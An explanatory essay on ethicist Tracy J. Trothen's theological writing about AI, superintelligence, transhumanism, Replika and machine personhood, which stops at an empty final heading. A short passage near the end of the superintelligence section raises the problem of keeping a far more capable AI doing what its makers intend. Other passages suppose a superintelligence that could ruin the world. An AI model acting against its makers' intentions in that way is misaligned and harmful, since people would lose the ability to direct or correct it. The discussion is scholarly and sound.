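# Tracy J. Trothen on Artificial Intelligence and Superintelligence: A Theological Assessment

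## Trothen's work on AI and the ideas it starts from

Tracy J. Trothen is a Canadian ethicist and an ordained minister of the United Church of Canada, a Protestant denomination. She writes on religion and technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), the enhancement of human bodies and minds, and the prospect of superintelligence, meaning a mind, here usually a machine, that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. She is professor of ethics at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, jointly appointed to the School of Religion and the School of Rehabilitation Therapy. According to her university staff profile, *Tracy J. Trothen*, she has written or edited 11 books. She also co-chairs the Artificial Intelligence Unit of the American Academy of Religion, a large scholarly association. Her fullest treatment of superintelligence is a textbook chapter she wrote with Calvin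 Mercer, a professor of religion at East Carolina University. Her most recent book on AI is a collaboration with Randall Reed of Appalachian State University.

Trothen came to AI fairly late. Her 1996 doctorate in theology was a feminist analysis of how the United Church had understood violence against women (Trothen, 2023, *Curriculum Vitae*). Her first book, published in 2003, was on the same subject, and another in 2012 dealt with the child sexual abuse policies of Canadian religious institutions. She also trained in clinical spiritual care, the work that chaplains do with patients and families, qualifying as a specialist in 2000 and as a supervisor of other practitioners in 2009. From 2016 to 2021 she was a registered psychotherapist in Ontario.

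She moved from there to technology through sport. In 2008 she published a chapter on genetic modification and the biblical idea that humans are made in God's image, in a collection about Christianity and athletes. She then wrote articles on gene doping and, in 2015, a book on religion and the debate over enhancing athletes. None of her books, articles or chapters from before 2021 has artificial intelligence in its own title.

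This background partly explains the questions she asks about new machines. Someone who has studied how churches handled abuse is likely to ask who holds power over a technology and who gets hurt by it, and in one of her 2017 chapters she examines the biological improvement of morals "from the margins". Her work in sport and rehabilitation keeps her attention on the body. Her work in spiritual care leads her to ask how a device affects a person's relationships and spiritual health, a concern that is rarer in writing on AI. She has also done practical health research, co-authoring trials of mindfulness training for older people with early cognitive decline and a study of moral distress among home care workers in Ontario.

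### Writings on technology and AI

Trothen and Mercer first published together in 2015, as editors of *Religion and Transhumanism*. Transhumanism is the movement that wants to use technology to radically extend human abilities and lifespan, perhaps to 500 healthy years. The volume had 24 authors and ran to 452 pages, according to Queen's University. A second collection, *Religion and Human Enhancement*, followed in 2017. Nathan R. Kollar, who reviewed it, counted Protestant, Catholic, Buddhist, Mormon and Jewish thinkers among the contributors. Around this time Trothen also co-chaired the American Academy of Religion's group on human enhancement and transhumanism, of which Mercer was the founding chair.

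Mercer and Trothen's textbook *Religion and the Technological Future* (2021) is the first of Trothen's books to discuss AI at length. It won a book prize from the International Society for Science and Religion, which made Trothen a fellow the same year.

In 2022 Trothen turned to machines already in use. She published an article on whether Replika, a companion chatbot, counts as a technology of spiritual enhancement, and another on assistive devices for aging adults, in which she called spiritual impact "a necessary consideration". She wrote a third article that year, on Christianity and moral enhancement, with Michael Buttrey and Moira McQueen. Two of the three appeared in a special issue of *Religions* that she edited with Mercer. For a later special issue, in *Theology and Science*, she and Mercer wrote that people can love science and technology and still seek the divine, without any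 "unhealthy, oppositional tension" between the two.

Reed and Trothen (2026) carry the practical turn further in *Understanding Religion and Artificial Intelligence*. Its nine chapters cover topics such as AI friends, military drones, AI art, sport and teaching, and machine consciousness comes up only in the eighth. Trothen had worked on several of these topics before, including Replika and assistive technology for the aging, which open the book, and sport, which has its own chapter. Reed and Trothen connect the topics through their account of how people set certain things apart as "Special". The book has no chapter on superintelligence, so the 2021 textbook is still the main source for Trothen's views on that subject.

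Another book with Mercer has been forthcoming for some time. Trothen's 2023 curriculum vitae listed it as *Transhumanism as a New Religious Movement*, under contract with Cambridge University Press for 2025. East Carolina University's *Calvin Mercer, PhD* gives the same title and marks it as forthcoming in 2025 "pending peer review". Mercer and Trothen have since summarized the book in *"New" New Religious Movements* under a new, tentative title, *Transhumanism and Faith*. The summary cites the 2026 book with Reed but still calls this one forthcoming. As of early December 2026 there is no sign that it has appeared.

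In religious studies, a new religious movement is a recently formed religious group outside the established traditions. According to the summary, Mercer and Trothen think transhumanism is a kind of faith, with its own prophets and its own story of human destiny, but probably not yet an organized movement of this sort, because it lacks firm boundaries and a central authority. Some smaller groups arguably do qualify. Mercer and Trothen's examples include the Church of Perpetual Life, which combines hopes of life extension with openly religious language and practice.

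From this they sketch several possible futures. Transhumanism could become one or more new religions, or existing traditions could absorb it. It could also remain a diffuse trust in technology that nobody calls religious. More speculatively, enhanced humans or AI systems might found religions of their own. They expect some mixture of these, and their main claim is that religion and transhumanism are already changing each other.

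### The 2021 textbook and its method

*Religion and the Technological Future* has eleven chapters. The early ones give background on transhumanism, religion and ethics, and the middle ones cover five kinds of enhancement: physical, cognitive, affective, moral and spiritual. The third of the book's four parts, "Going Beyond the Edge", covers the most radical possibilities. Mercer and Trothen begin it with cryonics, the freezing of a body or brain in the hope that later medicine can revive it. They then discuss mind uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer, and turn to superintelligence in chapter 10. The concluding chapter is about the future of religion.

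Students reach the superintelligence chapter after nine chapters about changing human beings, so they encounter a machine that outthinks everyone as the extreme case of enhancement. A textbook on computer science or public policy would more likely have started with the machine.

Most chapters cover the technology, then the religious issues, then the ethical ones, as Melanie Dzugan observed in a 2024 review for *Reading Religion*. The religious part relies on two broad comparisons. The first is between monotheistic religions (Judaism, Christianity and Islam) and what the authors call karmic religions, chiefly Hinduism and Buddhism. In the textbook's third chapter, *Transhumanism, the Posthuman, and the Religions*, Mercer and Trothen (2020) prefer these labels to "Western" and "Eastern" while admitting that they are imperfect too. A person who expects one life and one afterlife has a different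 stake in living for a thousand years than a person who expects many rebirths, and the authors ask readers how the doctrine of karma might have to change if people lived that long.

The other comparison is between liberal and conservative believers within a religion. Liberals, on this account, tend to think that God works through the natural world and human effort, which makes them open to science. Conservatives put more weight on human sinfulness and so hesitate to hand people powerful tools. Mercer and Trothen think attitudes to enhancement are messier than liberals in favor and conservatives against, because many liberals also care about social justice and worry that the rich will get the enhancements and decide what they are for. Some of these liberals end up opposing the technology altogether, and Mercer and Trothen predict "strange bedfellows" as a result.

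The scheme is adequate for a classroom but coarse, as they acknowledge. Nearly all their detailed examples are Christian because, they say, Jewish and Christian scholars have written the most about enhancement.

To frame ethical questions, Mercer and Trothen (2020), in *Radical Human Enhancement and Ethics*, suggest asking whether a technology heals or enhances, whether people are free to choose it, and whether it is just. Healing and enhancement are hard to separate. A pacemaker restores a normal heartbeat but also prolongs life, and laser surgery that gives a baseball player the eyesight normal among professional players would take most other people well beyond the normal range. On choice, they argue that autonomy is relational, meaning that a decision about one's own body also affects other people and that money and social position limit who can make it. On justice, they recommend co-design,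 which involves the people a technology will affect, especially those with little power, in its design from the start.

### Joint views and individual views

All this makes it hard to say what the authors believe. The publisher promises a discussion "without displaying bias for or against human enhancement", and Steve W. Lemke of New Orleans Baptist Theological Seminary confirmed in his review that they "do not prescribe any particular path forward". Chapters end with questions for students. On a typical page, the authors report that conservatives may think one thing and liberals another, so a reader who quotes a single sentence can easily mistake a view the authors are describing for one they hold.

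Trothen and Mercer seldom give a verdict on doctrine, but they are quite firm on procedure. They hold that marginalized groups must have a voice from the beginning of AI design, and that unjust societies will build unjust tools. They also argue in their own voice that religions are flexible enough to accept some radical enhancement. They disclose that both belong to the Christian Transhumanist Association, Trothen as a member and Mercer on its academic advisory council. Little can be inferred from this about how far either would go, since by their own description the association's creed has room for both cautious and ardent supporters. But it does suggest that neither regards the whole enterprise as an offense against God.

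It can also be hard to tell which author is speaking. Unmarked statements in the textbook belong to Mercer and Trothen jointly, and the book doesn't show who drafted them. The order of their names doesn't help either; Trothen notes in her curriculum vitae that on the edited volumes it does not make either of them the second editor. A view can safely be attributed to Trothen herself only where she signed the text alone or where the textbook marks the passage as hers.

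Some passages are attributed to Trothen individually. In one, introduced with "Professor Trothen explains", she argues that humans have "a divine mandate to create for the good", a risky venture that in her view calls for humility and some audacity. The ethics chapter is less explicit, attributing a position only to "one of your authors". This author holds that an enhancement becomes unacceptable, from a Christian perspective, when it makes people stop being bearers of God's image. In this view, that happens when they no longer value the interdependence of life or use their creativity for the well-being of the marginalized. The author is almost certainly Trothen, since she used the same vocabulary in the subtitle of a 2017 article, "Refocusing on Divine Image-Bearing and Interdependence".

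Mercer, who trained in biblical criticism and clinical psychology, has also written about superintelligence without Trothen, notably in "A Theological Assessment of Whole Brain Emulation", a chapter in *Religion and Human Enhancement*. (Whole brain emulation is another name for mind uploading.) Trothen co-edited the book, but that doesn't mean she shares the chapter's conclusions. The book also includes views that a United Church minister like her would not be expected to hold, such as those in "Mormonism Mandates Transhumanism" by Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association.

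### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across all or nearly all intellectual tasks. A program that can only play chess, even perfectly, is not AGI, but one that could also learn law or nursing theory as well as a capable student would come much closer. A superintelligence would be more capable than AGI, outdoing both the best lawyers and the best physicists.

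The singularity is the predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and changes human life irreversibly. *Research and Practice of AI Ethics* sets out the usual reasoning, which is that machines that reach the human level will be able to improve themselves and so will surpass it. The idea is most closely associated with the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil.

A posthuman is a being descended from humans, or made by them, that is no longer human in the present sense. Mercer and Trothen distinguish this from a transhuman, who is still a person but has abilities well outside the normal range. Usage varies a good deal. *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?* (2022) quotes the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More, who describes the posthuman as a future person able to exist in several "substrates", including a biological body. Mercer and Trothen's discussion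 of transhumanism is broader and includes sentient beings that develop apart from humans altogether, such as advanced robots, so their book about human enhancement also covers machines with no human ancestry.

The image of God (*imago Dei*) is the teaching, from the first chapter of Genesis, that humans are made in God's likeness. Theologians have disagreed for centuries about what this likeness is. Some identify it with a capacity such as reason. Others see it as the task of caring for creation, or as a relationship with God and other creatures. The theologian Philip Hefner, on whom Trothen draws, calls humans "created co-creators", meaning that God made them and gave them a share in the continuing work of creation. On that view, developing a technology can be a religious duty, provided that people do it humbly and for good ends.

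Eschatology is religious teaching about the final destiny of persons and of the world. In Christianity it includes the resurrection of the dead and the promise of "a new heaven and a new earth". In the mainstream Christian view, resurrection involves the whole person, with a transformed body. Mercer and Trothen distinguish this from the survival of a soul without its body. They think many Protestants talk about resurrection but actually believe that only the soul survives.

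## Superintelligence, God's sovereignty and the end of history

Mercer and Trothen discuss superintelligence in the last two chapters of their 2021 textbook, titled "Superintelligence: Bringing on the Singularity" and "Religion 2.0 and the Enhanced Technological Future" (British Library, 2021). They progress from AI that does one job well to a machine that some people might worship and others might see as a tool of the Antichrist.

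### From AGI to a "technological divinity"

Mercer and Trothen think superintelligence may follow if engineers build AGI, and they report the common view that the singularity would come soon after superintelligence. In the version Lemke summarizes, AI keeps teaching itself until it surpasses its makers. Mercer and Trothen take another route from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which is to map a human brain in such detail that a computer can run the copy.

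In his solo work, Mercer has changed his emphasis on how likely machines are to reach human-level intelligence. In *A Theological Embrace of Transhuman and Posthuman Beings* (2020), he allowed that they might never do so but thought the possibility worth exploring, even if only as a thought experiment. Four years later, in a review of Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he wrote that the debate had moved from whether AGI was possible to when it would arrive.

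The textbook then compares superintelligence with God. A superintelligence might be present everywhere, much as the Cloud is. With a long reach over the world's networks, it might also seem all-knowing and all-powerful. Mercer puts this more bluntly in his 2024 review, writing that superintelligence "dances around the attributes of deity", with the internet supplying the omniscience and robots the omnipotence.

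Mercer and Trothen then turn from the machine to the people making it. On page 188 they suggest that the project can look like "reaching for something transcendent beyond our finite and fallible selves", and they call its goal a "technological divinity". This is an interpretation of human motives, so it could be true even if the machine never worked. Engineers who think of themselves as entirely secular might still be acting on a religious longing.

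### Does a godlike machine rival God?

In the textbook's third chapter, Mercer and Trothen write that monotheists usually describe God as all-powerful, all-knowing, all-good, the creator of everything, and distinct from creation. A superintelligent machine would fall well short of that description. The Cloud consists of buildings full of computers, and a system running on it could reach only places with a connection. It could know only what people have recorded or what sensors pick up, which leaves out most of what anyone has ever thought. It could act through robots, but only while it had electricity. People would also have built it at a particular time. Great intelligence doesn't guarantee goodness either, and Mercer asks in the 2024 review whether people are creating "God" or "Devil" in the computer lab.

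Divine sovereignty is the belief that God has final authority over creation and its future. That authority doesn't depend on how strong any creature is, so a monotheist who thinks that God outranks empires and earthquakes can think the same about a superintelligence. People's beliefs about the machine are more likely to cause trouble than its power. Mercer and Trothen expect some of the faithful to see new technology "as a threat to their belief in the existence of God" and to the safety of the soul. Others might give a machine that seemed to know everything the trust they owe to God, which monotheists call idolatry because it treats part of creation as divine. Mercer repeats the warning in *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Calvin Mercer*, a 2026 exchange on the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters's newsletter, saying that extreme forms of transhumanism risk turning technology into an idol.

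Some traditions distinguish less sharply between God and creatures. Eastern Orthodox Christians teach *theosis*, in which God transforms people and raises them into the divine life, though Orthodox theologians do not say that anyone becomes fully God. The Mormon Transhumanist Association goes further and says, in a statement that Mercer and Trothen quote, that God "wasn't always God" and that humans should use religion, science and technology to become gods too. On that view, humans do not insult God by making something godlike.

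Pantheists, whom Mercer and Trothen associate mainly with Hinduism, hold that God is identical with everything that exists. On this view, it makes little sense to think of a computer as God's rival, since it would already be part of the one divine reality. A pantheist might still doubt that the machine was wise. In the Hindu teaching the textbook describes, people suffer from ignorance of their oneness with God, and a system could presumably hold every recorded fact without overcoming that ignorance.

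Mercer gives a bolder answer in the 2020 article. He argues that God is still creating, now through human "created co-creators", and that the results could include "perhaps more-advanced" species, among them superintelligence. If he is right, a superintelligence would be one of God's creatures and couldn't be a second God, but it could still disobey God, as humans do in Genesis. Mercer recognizes this difficulty and says that theologians still have to work out whether such beings would have free will or be fallen. Trothen uses the same idea of co-creation, but in the textbook passage marked as hers she says only that humans have a duty to create for the good, not that God would be the creator of a superintelligence.

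### Kurzweil's six epochs

Much of the religious material in the superintelligence chapter comes from Kurzweil, who divides the history of the universe into six epochs:

1. physics and chemistry
2. biology and DNA
3. brains
4. technology
5. the merger of human technology with human intelligence
6. the universe wakes up

According to Mercer's 2024 review, Kurzweil places humanity in the fourth epoch and close to the fifth. The fifth begins when a machine passes the Turing test, meaning people can't distinguish its intelligence from a human's. Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that this will happen by 2029, and he expects the singularity around 2045. In the last epoch, intelligence spreads until it saturates what he calls the "dumb matter" of the universe.

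Kurzweil's account of six epochs is structured like an eschatology. In it, history has a direction and a turning point, and ends with the whole cosmos changed, as in the biblical promise of a new heaven and a new earth. In their 2026 essay, Mercer and Trothen find "structural affinities" between the six epochs and some Christian and karmic accounts of the end, but note that Kurzweil departs from both "metaphysically and ethically".

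Kurzweil's account differs most from Christianity in leaving out God. In Genesis, God breathes life into the first humans, whereas in his account humans and their machines bring life to the stars. Christians hope for the end of history as a gift from God, but Kurzweil expects accelerating technology to bring it about, and his six epochs include no judgment or resurrection of the dead. A believer can fit a superintelligent machine into God's plan. Kurzweil's scheme conflicts with divine sovereignty more directly, because it is itself a plan for the universe that works without God.

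Mercer and Trothen also compare Kurzweil's idea of the universe waking up with enlightenment in the karmic religions. The comparison fits the metaphor better than the doctrine. A pantheist Hindu sage thinks the world is already divine and people only dream that it is made of separate things, so waking up corrects a mistake. Kurzweil thinks matter is dumb until intelligence reaches it, so the awakening changes the universe itself and not just how people see it.

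### How believers respond

Mercer and Trothen sort the likely reactions using the liberal and conservative scheme they use throughout the textbook. They report that believers at the conservative end see radical enhancement as an assault on divine sovereignty or a repeat of Babel, the story in Genesis 11 in which people build a tower to reach heaven and God scatters them. Lemke contrasts that story with Genesis 1, where God gives humans dominion over the earth, and asks where transhumanism belongs between the two. In the 2026 exchange, Mercer uses Babel against critics of AI, arguing that it is prideful to assume that only beings of the present human form could matter spiritually or morally.

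Premillennialists, who believe that Christ will return to a worsening world before reigning for a thousand years, respond more dramatically. As Mercer and Trothen describe the doctrine, the world is "irreformably evil" and only God can put it right. They trace a genre of writing on the Christian far right, dating from about 2010, in which transhumanist projects lead to the enslavement and destruction of humanity as part of the Antichrist's prophesied war against God. The evil machine doesn't threaten God's sovereignty in these accounts, because Scripture has foretold it and God wins the war.

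Mercer and Trothen are less neutral about these believers than the publisher's promise of an unbiased book suggests. They say that conservatives generalize their unease from "an anti-intellectual posture" and that premillennialism is "made to order" for people under psychological stress. This diagnosis recalls Mercer's earlier book *Slaves to Faith*, in which he examined fundamentalism as a therapist, though the textbook passage is by both authors. The diagnosis may explain why premillennialism appeals to people, but it doesn't help to decide whether the technology is dangerous, since a nervous person can be right about that.

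Liberal Christians have long taught that God works through humanity for progress, but Mercer and Trothen concede to the pessimists that two world wars, the Holocaust and later violence have damaged "the credibility of liberal optimism". Liberals who remain optimistic can treat a powerful technology as a means of grace, much like a doctor's hands. They still want to know who will benefit from it, and they are more likely to welcome it "if diverse voices get to contribute". Mercer and Trothen think that liberals and conservatives could both come to accept longer lives, which liberals would credit to God's grace and conservatives would justify by applying old texts in new ways.

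Survey evidence only partly fits the scheme. The Pew Research Center reported in 2022 that 79% of white evangelical Protestants in the United States thought widespread brain implants for faster thinking would be unacceptable meddling with nature, compared with 67% of white Protestants who were not evangelical, 68% of Black Protestants and 64% of Catholics. Evangelicals were the most likely to object, but a majority of every group did. Views differed more by level of religious commitment than by Christian group, with 81% of the highly committed objecting, compared with 50% of those with low commitment. Pew asked about implants, not superintelligence, so the figures are only a rough guide to how believers would react to superintelligence.

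### Risk, hope and justice

At best, a superintelligence would care about humanity's interests, and at worst it could ruin the world. In the third chapter, Mercer and Trothen ask whether people will survive "in good fashion" or "do ourselves in" with new technologies. They point out that splitting the atom produced both electricity for homes and a means of ending civilization. They regard the question of survival as religious because the answer depends partly on whether human nature is good. In the final chapter, they also describe a milder future in which enhancement makes people "at least somewhat stronger, smarter, happier, more moral, and more spiritual".

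Their firmest warning is about justice. On page 202, in a passage Dzugan quotes in *Reading Religion*, they write that technologies made in an unjust world "risk not only perpetuating but amplifying the values and judgements" behind the injustice. A superintelligence would be an extreme case, because a prejudiced system running everywhere could harm far more people than one prejudiced official can, and its apparent omniscience would make its decisions hard to dispute.

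Trothen gives her own explanation of how values get into machines in a passage that the textbook reprints, under her name, from another of her books. She agrees with several European philosophers that technology promotes efficiency and utility, whatever its makers intend. She also doubts that science is neutral, because people choose which questions to study and who takes part. Mercer's 2020 article relies on the opposite premise, that technology is value-neutral and does good "if guided in a healthy direction".

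If Mercer is right, people can build a superintelligence and then make sure good people are in charge of it. But if Trothen is right, the builders will already have settled much of what it values, and anyone who joins the discussion afterward will be too late. The textbook's warning about injustice and its demand that marginalized people take part in design from the start are both closer to Trothen's view.

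Mercer and Trothen observe that white men from Europe and America have largely led transhumanism. Lemke takes from the book the point that poorer people may be unable to afford the technologies and also tend to have no part in deliberations about them. In the 2026 essay, Mercer and Trothen add that corporations, militaries and states are investing heavily in AI for reasons that do not always fit with justice or compassion. Mercer reports that Kurzweil answers worries about access by saying that new technology is expensive only at first and that prices then fall. That may well be true of phones, but falling prices would eventually bring the benefits of a superintelligence to more people without giving them a say in what it was for.

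Mercer and Trothen want religious communities to help provide that say. They think these communities can contribute a belief in the worth of every person, practices of caring for the vulnerable, and long experience of criticizing idolatry and domination. The proposal needs more detail about how it would work. Religious institutions have abused power themselves, as Trothen knows from her early research, and they disagree with one another about most of these questions. Dzugan praises the textbook's attention to social and political context but thinks it misses a chance to go further. She notes, for example, that it quotes James Hughes, the Buddhist founder of democratic transhumanism, without defining the term.

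They clearly think the work should begin early. Lemke reads the whole textbook as a call for religious thinkers to speak up before people make irreversible decisions. He also thinks its central thesis is that the technological future is practically inevitable, which seems to leave religions with less to decide. The publisher's description of *Religion and the Technological Future* suggests the two ideas might fit together, since it says that the future is already here and that "it is up to us to decide its moral and religious shape". On this reading, believers can influence what kind of superintelligence arrives, but there is little discussion of not building one.

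Mercer and Trothen say little about the technical problem of control, which is how to make a system far more capable than its makers keep doing what they intend. They do not raise it in the 2026 essay. Mercer's 2020 article leaves the "considerable dangers" to Bostrom and others, and his review of Kurzweil has one line on efforts to "value-load" AI so that it is benevolent. Mercer and Trothen's remedy, wider participation, deals with whose values a superintelligence should have. Even if everyone affected agreed on those values, engineers would still have to get the machine to follow them. Control alone would not be enough either, since a perfectly obedient machine in the hands of a few rich men is close to what Mercer and Trothen fear.

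### Transhumanism as a faith

By 2026 Mercer and Trothen had moved from asking how religions might respond to such technology to asking whether devotion to it is itself religious. They call transhumanism a faith, meaning an orientation of "trust, hope, and ultimate concern". Some transhumanists treat their manifestos almost as scripture, and for some participants their gatherings work like rituals.

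Mercer and Trothen doubt that transhumanism should be called a new religious movement because it differs from older groups such as the Unification Church and the People's Temple. Those groups kept their members apart from society and gathered them around a central leader, whereas transhumanists mostly meet online, at conferences and in think tanks, and align themselves with mainstream science. Mercer and Trothen add that digital groups are changing what "new religious movement" means.

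Each of the five futures they describe would give AI a different religious role. If parts of transhumanism become new religions, their members might treat AI systems as sacred and write doctrines about them. If older religions absorb transhumanism instead, AI would become a tool for mission and pastoral care, and believers would have to judge which kinds of co-creation fit the character of God and which are idolatrous or unjust. In that case, people who already use the technology would argue about Babel and sovereignty within their own churches.

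A diffuse faith in technology would be harder to notice. Mercer and Trothen find signs of it in corporate culture and public policy, where people describe progress as inevitable and AI as a savior or a demon. Religions started by enhanced humans or by AI systems might have machine-written scriptures and perhaps "AI prophets". Mercer and Trothen do not assume that AI will become conscious, but they point out that people are already organizing their lives around the possibility. The mixture they expect could also vary by place. Transhumanism might stay a secular interest of the elite in one country and blend with local religion in another.

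The essay names nine groups that are arguably both transhumanist and religious, and says that many of them believe in an emerging technological deity. The word "many" is needed because the list includes the Christian Transhumanist Association, to which both authors belong. Its members affirm that God is renewing creation and calls people to help, which puts technology in God's service.

The Turing Church, also on the list, is a better example of people who expect to make a god. *Blessed by the algorithm*, a study of religious ideas about AI online, describes it as a transhumanist movement that grew out of several online spaces. Its leading members reason that if gods ever existed, there is no sign of them now, but that technology can produce them. One of them, Prisco, expects humans to "find Gods, build Gods, become Gods", and to resurrect the dead with advanced engineering. Kurzweil's six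 epochs include no resurrection; Prisco's account does, though humans would perform it. A god built this way could be immensely powerful, but it would owe its existence to the people who made it, which is the reverse of what monotheists mean by a sovereign God.

The newest group on the list is the Church of Molt, also known as Crustafarianism. Mercer and Trothen describe it as a church for AI, not humans.

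## Personhood and human uniqueness

A church for AI raises the question of whether a machine could be a person. Christian theologians usually approach this question through the teaching that humans are made in the image of God, which they have long used to explain what sets humans apart from other creatures.

In *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Dorobantu (2022) sorts interpretations of the image of God into three groups. In the oldest, the image is a capacity that only humans have, usually the intellect. Few people support this reading today, because biologists have found at least rudimentary forms of most such capacities in other animals. In the second, the image is a task. A king in the ancient Near East was the image of a god because he ruled on the god's behalf, and in Genesis all humans receive that office and look after the earth for God. In the third, the image is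 a relationship. Humans resemble God, whom Christians describe as three persons in one, through their bonds with God and each other.

The first reading treats reason as the image of God, so a machine that reasoned better than any human would bear that image too. People could still reason, so they might keep their dignity, but they could no longer claim to be unique. A person who had lost the ability to reason would also seem to bear less of the image than the machine.

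The machine threatens the second reading only once people put it in charge of something. Dorobantu thinks they might do so willingly, and cites factory farming and climate change as signs that humans have not set a high standard. Even then, a believer could reply that God appointed humans to the task, and that the appointment still holds if a machine could do it better.

Better reasoning in a machine hardly affects the third reading. A much less clever machine would be a harder test of that reading if people befriended it and believed it cared about them.

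### Trothen on interdependence

Trothen divides the interpretations a little differently in *Moral Bioenhancement through An Intersectional Theo-Ethical Lens* (2017), where her three categories are reason, self-determination and relationship. She includes the task under relationship, as a responsibility to create for the good of all life.

Trothen rejects the reading based on reason because it denies full personhood to children and to people with cognitive impairments. She draws on the theologian John Swinton's idea of "body memory". People with advanced dementia who have lost most of their recall may still respond when others say the rosary or sing hymns, so memory and identity can't be only a matter of rational thought. Self-determination suits the North American ideal of independence, but she thinks that ideal is partly an illusion, since even someone who makes breakfast alone relies on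 farmers, truckers and grocery stockers.

That leaves relationship, which for Trothen includes mutual dependence. People need God, each other and the rest of creation, and God needs people to take part in divine work in the world. She therefore considers vulnerability a virtue, though a transhumanist might see it as a defect to repair.

The article is about moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs or brain stimulation to make people morally better. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that governments should eventually make it compulsory, like fluoride in tap water, because technology is making it easier to destroy the world. Trothen objects that a virtue in one person may be a vice in another. Someone in an abusive relationship may need more self-interest and less self-sacrifice, while research she cites suggests that the wealthy tend to lack empathy. The drugs are also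 imprecise. The hormone oxytocin, for example, makes people more altruistic, but only toward members of their own group.

Trothen's most telling example is a care home resident with dementia who becomes violent. She asks whether increasing the empathy of the staff and managers might be more therapeutic than the obvious response of giving the resident a drug that reduces aggression.

She concludes that "for now moral bioenhancements are unwarranted" and prefers better education, possibly along with spiritual practices or the psychedelic psilocybin. She allows for possible exceptions for people with neurological barriers to moral behavior, but even these make her uneasy because people judge what counts as a barrier by their own society's norms. In a companion chapter, *Moral Bioenhancement from the Margins* (2017), she also finds "cautious justification" for some uses and asks whose voices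 are missing from the debate.

Two of her claims in the article matter for machines, although she does not apply them to AI. The first is that bearing God's image is "not contingent on being human per se". She writes that it depends on accepting God's grace to reflect divine qualities imperfectly. The claim is clear and hers alone, but her argument for it is loose. She reasons that humans appeared very late in a universe almost 14 billion years old, which doesn't show that anything else can bear the image.

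Trothen's second claim is that people lose the image of God when they stop valuing the interdependence of life and refuse to use their creativity for others, particularly the marginalized. The claim appears in the textbook passage that is almost certainly hers.

This second claim is hard to reconcile with her statement that God's image confers "unearned dignity on every person". If people do nothing to earn the image, it is odd that they can lose it by having the wrong values. The word "refuse" doesn't exclude a person with dementia, who isn't refusing anything. But a thoroughly selfish person would still seem to lose the image and presumably keep the dignity, so the dignity would have to come from something other than the image.

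On this account, a machine would have to accept grace and value its dependence on others to get closer to bearing God's image. Better reasoning would not bring it closer. Trothen does not say whether a machine could accept grace or value its dependence.

### Replika and spiritual health

The programmer Eugenia Kuyda developed Replika while grieving for her best friend, Roman Mazurenko, who had died in a car accident. She built an early version from his messages. By 2022 the chatbot had more than 10 million registered users, according to the company.

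Trothen's article "Replika: Spiritual Enhancement Technology?" appears in *Ethics, Religion, and Spiritual Health* (2022), the collection she edited with Mercer, but she wrote it alone. She writes as a specialist in spiritual care and uses a tool from that profession, the Spiritual Assessment and Intervention Model. The model names three core spiritual needs:

- meaning and direction
- self-worth and belonging to a community
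- loving and being loved, which often requires reconciliation after a relationship breaks down

Everyone has these needs to some degree, and a person whose needs go unmet may suffer spiritual distress. Trothen counts a technology as a spiritual enhancement if it could help meet those needs. Under this modest definition, the technology need not have a spirit or be about religion.

Her evidence comes from other people's studies of companion machines. One group of researchers found that relationships with chatbots can improve users' sense of well-being, and the only significant downside they reported was stigma, or the fear of it. In a European and Japanese project, people who spent up to 18 hours over two weeks with the robot Pepper had better mental health and felt less lonely. But Pepper sometimes failed to recognize faces or to read scripture accurately, some people found it too weird, and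 the manufacturer stopped production after selling about 27,000.

Trothen concludes that Replika may help with some spiritual needs, but only if people use it to supplement human contact and spiritual expertise, not replace them. She also worries that companion machines go mainly to people who are isolated, ill or cognitively impaired, and that a bot could make some of them feel more alienated. She presents the article as a conversation starter built on "what if" questions.

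The evidence supports only that cautious conclusion. Reduced loneliness after two weeks with a robot is encouraging, but it isn't the same as belonging to a community, and she reports no measurements of how well Replika meets its users' three needs. The third need looks like the hardest for a chatbot to meet. A companion that always affirms its user has nothing to forgive, and if relationship includes mutual dependence, as Trothen argued in 2017, a friendship in which only the user can be lonely is not a full relationship.

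Trothen asks throughout how the chatbot affects the person using it. A user's comfort can be real whether or not Replika is a person, so the article can reach its conclusion without settling that question.

### The Model of the Special

Reed and Trothen's Model of the Special also starts with the people who use AI. It develops the work of Ann Taves, a scholar of religion who studies how people set some things apart from the ordinary. Trothen, Kwok and Lee (2024) summarize her theory in *AI and East Asian Philosophical and Religious Traditions*. Someone has a striking experience and, influenced by religion, culture, emotion and the workings of the brain, ascribes an extraordinary quality or cause to it. People then protect the special thing with prohibitions and taboos, which makes it hard to criticize.

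Special things can become ordinary again. When surgeons first operated on the heart in the mid-20th century, many people asked whether humans should tamper with it at all, but heart surgery is now routine.

AI seems to be moving the other way, at least for some people. Most people use it to find a route or write an email without a second thought, but some treat a chatbot as a source of divine wisdom, and Elon Musk has compared developing AI to "summoning a demon". Reed and Trothen's category of the Special covers both reverence and dread. This is useful because people who worship a machine and people who fear it as a demon both credit it with powers beyond those of a tool. The second part of their book adds a complication by looking at art and sport, which people already set apart before AI arrives.

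In their eighth chapter, Reed and Trothen apply the idea to the mind and ask whether consciousness is itself a Special thing. The chapter's title begins with a condolence, "I'm So Sorry For Your Loss". A chatbot can write that sentence as fluently as a friend can, but many people would still feel that the chatbot's version was missing something, because nobody was sorry. They think consciousness is missing, and they defend its special status much as earlier generations defended that of the heart.

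Asking the question this way lets scholars study how people treat AI without first solving the problem of consciousness. They can also explain some otherwise puzzling behavior. For example, in 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum created ELIZA, a simple program that responded like a psychotherapist. Users credited it with understanding and empathy, even when he firmly insisted that it was a machine. The Special also counters complacency among people who are certain that no machine could ever be conscious, since they may be protecting a taboo.

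But the model can't show whether a machine is a person. If two chatbots behaved identically but only one was conscious, people would revere, fear or ignore both in the same ways, so a description of those reactions couldn't show which one could suffer. People's reactions are also unreliable evidence of personhood. ELIZA's users saw a mind where there was none, and, as Trothen pointed out in 2017, theologians who prized reason denied full personhood to some human beings. Deciding whether it is wrong to delete a chatbot will require another argument.

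Mercer and Trothen are similarly noncommittal in their 2026 essay, where they write that they "do not presume that AI consciousness or personhood will emerge". They are declining to predict rather than denying the possibility, and the sentence leaves open what they would say if a machine did seem to be conscious.

### The "machine-Other"

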